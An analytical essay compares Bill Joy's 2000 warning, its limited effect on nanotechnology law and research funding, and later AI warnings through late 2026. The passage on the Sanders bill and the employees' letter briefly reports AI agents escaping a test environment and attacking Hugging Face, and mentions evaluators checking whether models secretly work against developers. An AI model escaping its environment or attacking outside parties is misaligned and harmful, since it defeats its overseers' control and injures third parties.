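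Brown and Duguid also considered Joy's other two technologies, nanotechnology and robotics. Drexler and a colleague, who had worked with them at Xerox, had shown in simulations that nanomachines were possible in theory, but nobody had a detailed plan for building one. Brown and Duguid worried even less about robots, which they said could not learn in any significant way and lacked a five-year-old's common sense. Deep learning has since made that part of the reply out of date. Their general point doesn't depend on it, since governments and customers can also restrain a machine that learns.

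Brown and Duguid thought Joy's warning was worthwhile. They compared him with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to starvation, and H.G. Wells, who thought technology would crush society. In their view, both men made "self-unfulfilling prophecies", which helped to prevent what they predicted by prompting people to act. Brown and Duguid offered no evidence that either man had this effect, and the idea is hard to test. If no plague of nanomachines ever appears, Joy may have prevented it, or he may have been wrong. The only way to tell is to find out what people did after reading him.

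Karin, who directed a national partnership of supercomputer centres, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but welcomed the debate. He thought engineers had a professional duty to consider the social effects of their work, and he asked why Joy had left out ordinary computing, which already raised hard questions about privacy.

Nanotechnology researchers were much less welcoming to Joy. Sarewitz and Woodhouse write that after some respectful early coverage, the researchers "mobilized like antibodies to neutralize him". Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules, said self-replicating nanobots would never be real. John Armstrong, a former head of research at IBM, advised anyone worried about a future without people to rent Woody Allen's comedy *Sleeper*.

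Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that technical objections alone can't explain so much hostility. If uncontrollable self-replicating machines are possible, there is a good case for giving up some research. Most scientists find giving up research unthinkable, so they have a strong motive to call the machines impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz admit that this is speculation. Even if it is true, Smalley could still be right about the chemistry.

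### News coverage of nanotechnology

Bennett and Sarewitz counted mentions of nanotechnology in the newspapers and magazines in the Lexis-Nexis database and found 183 in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They think Joy's essay may have contributed about as much to this rise as the growth of nanotechnology research did.

But 2000 was also the first year of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a US government programme whose funding grew from an initial $270 million to $961 million by 2004. Officials had been preparing it since 1998 and unveiled it a few months before the essay appeared, so Joy can't have caused it, and it would have attracted coverage without him. Bennett and Sarewitz suggest that universities promoted their results more aggressively to get a share of the money, and much of the coverage was about new results from particular laboratories rather than danger.

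The timing of the increase is also evidence against a very large effect. Annual mentions rose by about 1,570 between 1999 and 2003, but only 240 of that (15%) came in 2000, the year of the essay. By 2003 federal spending had grown a great deal, and *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about deadly swarms of nanorobots, had been a national bestseller.

Coverage of AI provides a rough comparison, because Joy warned about intelligent robots in the same essay. The share of New York Times articles about AI did not start to rise sharply until late 2009. If Joy had been the main cause of the stories about nanotechnology, we would expect stories about AI to have increased at least somewhat at the same time. The federal programme is a better explanation, because it applied only to nanotechnology.

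### Money for social research

In September 2000, five months after the essay, the National Science Foundation (NSF) held a two-day workshop on the societal implications of nanotechnology. Some participants evidently had Joy in mind. Armstrong's chapter in the resulting book is subtitled "Why the Future Needs Us". But Sarewitz, who attended, recalls that most participants mainly wanted to know how to advance nanotechnology and its benefits. The book's introduction recommended social research partly because it would "boost the NNI's success".

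The decision to pay for such research followed older examples. The Human Genome Project had been funding studies of its ethical, legal and social implications for a decade, and the government's climate programme had a similar component. In 1999 a presidential advisory committee co-chaired by Joy had also recommended research on the social and economic effects of information technology. Joy may therefore have had some influence on the nanotechnology programme through the committee's report, which was written before he published his warning.

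The NSF spent about $10 million on this social research in the first four years. Grants ranged from about $30,000 to $1.7 million and paid for work on subjects such as the history of a microscope, ethical issues and how to hold public discussions. For comparison, the law required the genome project to spend 5% of its budget on social research.

| Nanotechnology spending over the first four years | Total | The $10 million as a share | What 5% would have been |
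|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $750 million | 1.3% | $37.5 million |
| All federal agencies | $2.7 billion | 0.4% | $135 million |

Bennett and Sarewitz found that social scientists had shown almost no interest in nanotechnology during the 1990s, and concluded that federal money had created the field of social research on the subject. But grants began in about 2001, only about a year after Joy's essay, so some of these scholars might eventually have responded to him without funding.

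### The nanotechnology law of 2003

President George W. Bush's administration supported a law to make the programme more secure, and it took effect on 3 December 2003. U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. Its aims included American leadership in the technology and faster commercial use, a clear rejection of the relinquishment Joy had proposed.

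The same law required the programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It also ordered a study of how to develop nanotechnology responsibly, covering subjects such as self-replicating machines, their release into nature, defensive technologies and AI. Joy had discussed all four subjects, but Drexler had also discussed them fourteen years earlier.

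The history of the clause on AI is unusually well documented. On 9 April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on the societal implications of nanotechnology. The witnesses included Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. Brad Sherman, a Democratic representative from California, asked them how long it would take AI to surpass human intelligence. According to *House Science Committee*, a summary of the hearing, their answers ranged from 25 to 45 years, which would mean between 2028 and 2048.

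Sherman then proposed an amendment on "nonhuman intelligence", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*. Bennett and Sarewitz confirm that the AI wording reflected the concerns of a single representative. One member could get it included because Congress usually passes science bills by unanimous consent. Any member can hold up such a bill, so its sponsors have good reason to accommodate minor requests. The clause is therefore not evidence that Congress as a whole feared superintelligence.

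Sherman had less success with funding. He and another Democrat, Chris Bell, asked the committee to reserve 5% of research funds for social and ethical questions, but the law sets no such share. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) describes a lively argument about "grey goo" and refers readers to Crichton's novel. By then a politician could have learned of Joy's scenario from that bestseller without having heard of Joy.

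### Two centres and a decade of papers

The law also called for a centre to study the social effects of nanotechnology. In August 2004 the NSF invited universities to compete for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society, which would receive about $2.6 million a year for five years. Bennett and Sarewitz report that Senate staff pushed for a centre because they thought the University of South Carolina could win it, and the senior Democrat on their committee represented that state.

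Arizona State University won instead, with $6.2 million, and the University of California, Santa Barbara, received $5 million for another centre (Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology*). South Carolina got a smaller project, according to *Scientists to assess societal implications of nanotechnology* (2005). Bennett and Sarewitz worked at Arizona State and wrote their history while the competition was still open, so they had an interest in showing that the subject needed more research.

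Both centres kept their NSF funding until August 2016. *Research Network Emergence* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) found 1,760 social science papers on nanotechnology from 1990 to early 2013, a large number for a subject that social scientists had ignored in the 1990s. It is less clear whether this work amounted to a field, since only 40% of the 467 authors with at least two papers belonged to a connected group of co-authors. Authors from the Arizona centre were at the middle of the network, but the centre's own grant paid for the study.

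The community also broadened. Its researchers had helped found the Society for the Study of Nanoscience and Emerging Technologies, which later replaced "Nanoscience" in its name with "New". In May 2016, 110 people attended the Arizona centre's closing event (Bell, in *Final Gathering of the Center for Nanotechnology in Society*). So a research community formed after Joy's essay and lasted at least a decade while the government paid for its main centres.

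### Joy's share

Bennett and Sarewitz see the social provisions of the 2003 law as a response to a public debate that began at about the time of Joy's essay, but they immediately add "Or perhaps not", because most of the law is about speeding up nanotechnology. Their other evidence also suggests that Joy had little influence on the provisions. The congressional staff who drafted the law told them they wanted to correct a mistake in the genome project, which had kept its social research separate from its science. One called this "common sense".

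Other people were also raising concerns. The ETC Group, which had campaigned against genetically modified crops, had published a summary of nanotechnology research in 1999, asking who would profit and what the new materials might do to health and the environment. Congress had also had long disputes over nuclear waste, cloning and modified food, and might have wanted to avoid another one even if Joy had written nothing.

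The clearest effect Joy may have had is the study that Congress ordered on self-replicating machines. Legislators probably would not have asked about them if nobody famous had made them a topic of conversation. But Crichton, who was also famous, may also have influenced the request, as may Drexler's colleague Peterson, who testified in person.

By early 2005, Bennett and Sarewitz write, scientists' criticism had kept Joy's and Drexler's scenario out of most mainstream discussion of nanotechnology's effects on society. Joy may have helped social scientists get government grants, but what they studied was much closer to the ETC Group's concerns than to his.

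A few scholars took up a milder version of Joy's proposal. Sarewitz and Woodhouse saw no reasonable alternative to slowing some nanotechnology research and its commercial use so that the public and regulators could keep up. They pointed out that biologists had paused some genetic research in the 1970s while working out safety rules. They also agreed with Joy that powerful technology was becoming available to ever smaller groups. Neither the law nor the nanotechnology programme included a slowdown.

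### What happened to the warning about AI

The AI clause was still in the U.S. Code (2018), although the law's funding authorisations had ended with the 2008 budget year (Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*). The clause's only visible result was that the NSF listed the development of AI among the possible subjects for the new centre. The Arizona centre's work, as Youtie and colleagues describe it, consisted of training, public discussion and placing social scientists in laboratories, none of which was technical research on keeping AI under control.

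There is also no sign that Sherman got his interest in AI from Joy. In *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*, which was about the danger of creating a "successor species", Sherman (2007) quoted Peterson on how to judge predictions of the future. She and Kurzweil had testified before his committee, so he had heard about advanced AI from people who had been writing about it for years.

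It is harder to say whether any AI researcher or funder acted on the essay. Bennett and Sarewitz mention none, but they were writing about nanotechnology and had no reason to look. In Field's small experiment, Joy's essay was among the alarming passages that had little effect on AI researchers, but readers in 2000 might have reacted differently.

Joy's remedy also made a new field of AI safety unlikely. He argued that defences against dangerous robots would be unachievable or as dangerous as the robots. A researcher who believed him would have stopped working on robots rather than started working on how to make them safe. A count of papers, conferences or grants would miss such a decision. Joy wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous, but he did not think he had reached that point and was still trying to make software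 more reliable.

Joy tried to continue the discussion. He had raised the issues at two Aspen Institute events and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed nuclear arms control since 1957. He left Sun in 2003 and later became a partner in the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. Peterson's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* quotes a talk Joy gave at the TED conference some years after the essay, in which he said, "We can't pick the future, but we can steer the future." He still thought that more technology could not solve the problem, but he now emphasised better policy and the use of markets.

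The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also dates from 2000, but the shared year is only weak evidence that Joy influenced it. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, could have found the idea of superhuman AI in Good's 1965 paper or in the books by Kurzweil and others that had alarmed Joy. He also began with nearly the opposite aim, since he wanted to bring superhuman AI about sooner and made its dangers the priority only later. Any debt to Joy is unproven unless stronger evidence turns up, such as a letter from 2000 in which Yudkowsky or an early donor credited Joy.

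There is clearer evidence that Gates remembered Joy, since he named Joy alongside Musk in January 2015, almost fifteen years after the essay.

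## How 2000, 2015 and later warnings compare

Joy's essay led to no known research programme on controlling AI, whereas FLI was funding 37 projects fourteen months after Hawking's article in The Independent. The two episodes differed in more than one way, so this comparison can't establish that any single difference, such as Musk's money, was the reason.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill explained in 1843 when such a conclusion would be sound. His "method of difference" compares two cases that are alike in every respect except one. If something happens in only one of them, that difference is its cause, or a necessary part of its cause. A farmer who sows the same wheat in two neighbouring plots and fertilises only one can attribute a heavier harvest there to the fertiliser. If she also waters only that plot, she can't tell whether the water or the fertiliser caused the difference, or whether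 the fertiliser works only in wet soil.

The episodes of 2000 and 2014–15 differ in at least seven respects.

| | 2000 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's standing | Leading computer scientist, little known to the public | Known worldwide, but none an AI researcher |
| Number of speakers | One | Three, over nine months |
| Action asked for | Stop dangerous research | Mostly none in the warnings; more research in the open letter |
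| Money attached | None | $10 million from Musk |
| Organisations ready to receive it | None working on the control of AI | Four institutes |
| Support from researchers in the field | Little, and open hostility in nanotechnology | Dozens of signatures within days |
| State of the technology | Robots that could hardly learn | Rapid progress in deep learning |

Any one of the seven, or any combination of them, could account for the different outcomes. That makes 2⁷ − 1 = 127 possible explanations, and these two cases alone can't rule out any of them.

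### What each difference would explain

Hawking's and Musk's greater fame would mainly explain the news coverage. Joy received far more attention than Drexler had for a similar warning, which suggests that fame brings an audience. There is much less evidence that fame persuades people, since the one experiment that varied only a message's source found almost no difference.

Having three speakers may have helped keep the subject in the news, because each new statement gave journalists a reason to return to it. But there is no record of any grant or research project depending on the number of celebrities who spoke.

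The difference between what Joy and the 2015 letter asked for probably mattered more. A roboticist who agreed with Joy had to consider giving up his work, while a computer scientist who signed the letter was asking for more research and could hope to get funding for it. This would explain why LeCun and Horvitz signed although neither shared the celebrities' fears. However, the request for research came mainly from the letter, not from the celebrities' warnings.

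Money is the best-supported explanation, because grant records show what it funded. Joy's essay also offers a comparison closer to Mill's condition. He warned about nanotechnology and robots in the same text, so his fame, tone and remedy were the same for both. The National Science Foundation then spent about $10 million, the same sum Musk later pledged, on social research into nanotechnology, and a research community formed. AI had no comparable programme, and no comparable community has been documented. But nanotechnology was also growing much faster than AI at the time, so money was not the only difference.

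The existing institutes would explain why events moved so quickly in 2015. FLI could ask for proposals a week after Musk's announcement. In 2000 the nearest equivalent was the new Singularity Institute, which at first aimed to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI.

The role of researchers' support is harder to determine because the warnings may have prompted some of it, though probably not the support of those who acted first.

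Progress in deep learning could explain several of the other differences, including researchers' support and Musk's donation. Software engineering for AI grew quickly without any celebrity's warning, which makes progress the strongest alternative to money as an explanation.

### Joy with a fund, and 2015 without the speeches

If Joy had offered $10 million for research in April 2000, and an institute had been ready to distribute it, the money would have paid for about 70 projects at the average size of FLI's grants, excluding the grant to Bostrom's centre. Joy would also have had to ask for more research instead of asking for research to stop.

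Grants in 2000 would surely have attracted applicants. Many would probably have been social scientists, lawyers and engineers working on reliable software, because the robots of the time could do little that needed controlling. Some theoretical work was possible, since Russell's later argument about incomplete objectives needs only mathematics. Finding new funding when the grants ran out would have been harder. Open Philanthropy took over from Musk as the field's main donor in 2016 and 2017, but GiveWell, from which it grew, did not exist until 2007. The most likely result would have been a small community that lasted about as long as its grants, as happened with the two nanotechnology centres.

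If Musk had made his gift but he, Hawking and Gates had said nothing in public, Tallinn would still have paid for the Puerto Rico conference, and the committee of AI researchers would still have organised it. The letter would have lost most of its headlines and many of its nearly 7,000 signatures, but probably few of the first 70.

FLI might also have received fewer applications. It had about 300 for 37 grants, so even if half had stayed away, four teams would have competed for each grant, though the weakest winners might have been slightly worse. What would have happened with OpenAI is less certain, because Altman might not have thought of approaching Musk.

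By these estimates, money and an institute would have made a considerable difference in 2000, but little except the publicity would have changed in 2015 without the speeches. The 2015 estimate assumes that Musk would have given the money even if he had never spoken, and whether he would have is the most difficult question. The estimates also rest on the same records as the earlier judgements about grants, so we need other cases to confirm those judgements.

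### Five later warnings

FLI organised two of the later warnings, a letter in March 2023 asking for a pause in AI development and a statement on superintelligence in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about extinction in May 2023. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Two months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower progress. He had helped to assess FLI's grant applications in 2015.

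| Warning | Who made it | Request | Documented result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | Musk, Bengio, Russell and eventually more than 30,000 others | AI companies should stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months | No leading company paused |
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio, Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Wide publicity, but no decision clearly due to it |
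| Superintelligence statement, 22 October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and many thousands of others | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | No ban; a bill in Congress with no documented link |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | Nearly 1,300 AI company employees within days | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research | Support from OpenAI and Anthropic |
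| Amodei's essay, 12 September 2026 | Amodei | Outside evaluators in AI companies, and coordination among companies and governments | Evaluators at Anthropic in October and, with less access, at OpenAI in November |

The pause letter had famous signatories and made a precise request. Any AI company could have complied by pausing training, but a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind. Musk signed, and less than four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI. Amodei now writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. That may be right, but he ran one of the companies that FLI had asked to stop.

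By signing the extinction statement, the heads of three leading companies acknowledged the danger without promising to do anything about it. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November, but its government had already shown interest in April, five weeks before the statement, when it announced a £100 million AI taskforce.

Eleven months after the superintelligence statement, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law with much the same aim. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written rules. But Sanders's office justified the bill by citing recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' controls, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

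In the most serious of these incidents, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2025 statement may also have influenced the bill, but the incidents are its stated reason. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. The day before the bill's launch, President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

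*Pacing the Frontier* came out about a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, as Gold (2026) notes in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The attack is a confounder because it could have prompted both the signatures and the companies' friendly replies. Altman said on the day of the letter that the industry might have to pace development, and Gold connects his remark with the escaped models.

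The letter's wording also made it easier to sign. The blogger Mowshowitz observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the employees asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, so people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. FLI's 2015 letter had won over sceptics in a similar way.

In September the White House announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. This is close to what the employees wanted, but no document connects the two.

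### What followed Amodei's essay

Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He immediately committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access.

Six days later, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. They may not invest that much; OpenAI's early donors gave far less than the $1 billion promised. In mid-October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, began working inside Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they received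 office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings.

METR reported that by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments within six months. That is roughly 40 times AI Impacts' estimate of what the whole AI safety field spent in 2014, though the commitments may cover several years.

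Altman promised on the day of the essay that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo's team of six, for example, has four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

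Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who complains that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

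Governments were less receptive to a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China. Later that month Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that included outside auditors, but it was voluntary.

### Fame, control or a request someone can meet

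Fame does not explain these results well. The pause letter and the superintelligence statement had the best-known signatories, but no one who could grant their requests did so. METR, which few newspaper readers had heard of, ended up working inside Anthropic.

A person's control over whether a proposal is carried out explains its success better than their fame does. Amodei made all three proposals on the same day and to the same readers, so his fame can't explain why some got further than others. Evaluators arrived soonest and had the most access at his own company. They came later and saw less at OpenAI, where he had no authority, and governments rejected the slowdown he wanted. Musk's gift fits the same pattern because he could spend his own money without anyone's permission.

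Amodei also took a more expensive step within his own company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he reported that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says the delay is at least six weeks. She adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile kept releasing their most advanced models.

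But people who can act on their own warnings don't always do so. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes the policy specialist Charlie Bullock, who says that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill and that it contained none of the sensible measures in Amodei's essay. If Bullock is right, Amodei acted on his warning in one part of the company but not in its lobbying, which he controls as much as its training schedule.

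Anthropic's actions are also hard to attribute to the essay, because the essay and the evaluators' access may both have resulted from the same decision. A chief executive who has decided to admit evaluators can do so without publishing anything, and Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had already reviewed several of its risk reports over the past year. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, the faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, and neither was someone else's warning. The employees' letter did influence at least his language, since he adopted its phrase and linked to it.

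Altman's promise is better evidence that a public statement can change what someone else does. He answered Amodei within the day and on the same point. But *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express quotes him as saying that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. When OpenAI announced its programme in November, it cited the White House accord and did not mention his promise. The essay may have led Altman to commit himself sooner than he otherwise would have, and in stronger terms than OpenAI was later willing to honour.

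People who control AI companies also have interests that make their warnings less credible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hawking had no such interest, but he also didn't run a company where he could install an evaluator.

In both 2015 and September 2026, somebody was equipped to meet the request. In 2015 an institute was ready to pay professors who applied for grants, and in 2026 METR had the money and staff to send people to Anthropic. Nobody could meet Joy's request in 2000 because it was unclear exactly which research to stop. The extinction statement contained no specific request.

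The pause letter is the exception. AI companies had everything they needed to stop training, but people also have to be able to comply without losing too much to a competitor. The employees of 2026 recognised this when they described the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. We have to judge whether people are able to comply before we know whether they did, because otherwise no case could disprove the explanation.

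With that addition, having a manageable request explains more of the cases than fame does. It also explains some that control doesn't, such as the professors who applied to FLI. But requests are easier to manage when they are modest. Evaluators can report what they find, but they can't slow anything down by themselves. Two researchers quoted by Common Dreams feared that companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

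### What seven famous cases can't show

These cases are a poor sample for testing how much fame matters to a warning's effect, because people remember them for being famous. A fair test would include warnings by unknown engineers, some of which may have changed a company's plans without press coverage. Omitting them makes fame look more necessary than it is. The test would also include forgotten celebrity warnings about AI that led to nothing, since omitting those makes fame look more effective than it is.

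The seven cases are also not independent. Musk took part in 2014 and 2023, Russell co-wrote Hawking's article and signed the pause letter, and FLI organised the 2015 open letter and two of the later warnings. Amodei signed the extinction statement and the employees' letter before he wrote his essay. An early warning may therefore have contributed to a later one that received the credit, for instance by showing the later one's organisers that researchers will sign a request for preparation more readily than a request to stop.

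The warnings have also had different amounts of time to produce results. Scholars had 26 years to look for effects of Joy's essay, but Amodei's was less than three months old when OpenAI's evaluators were getting started. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and a law requiring evaluators or banning superintelligence would change the last column of the table.
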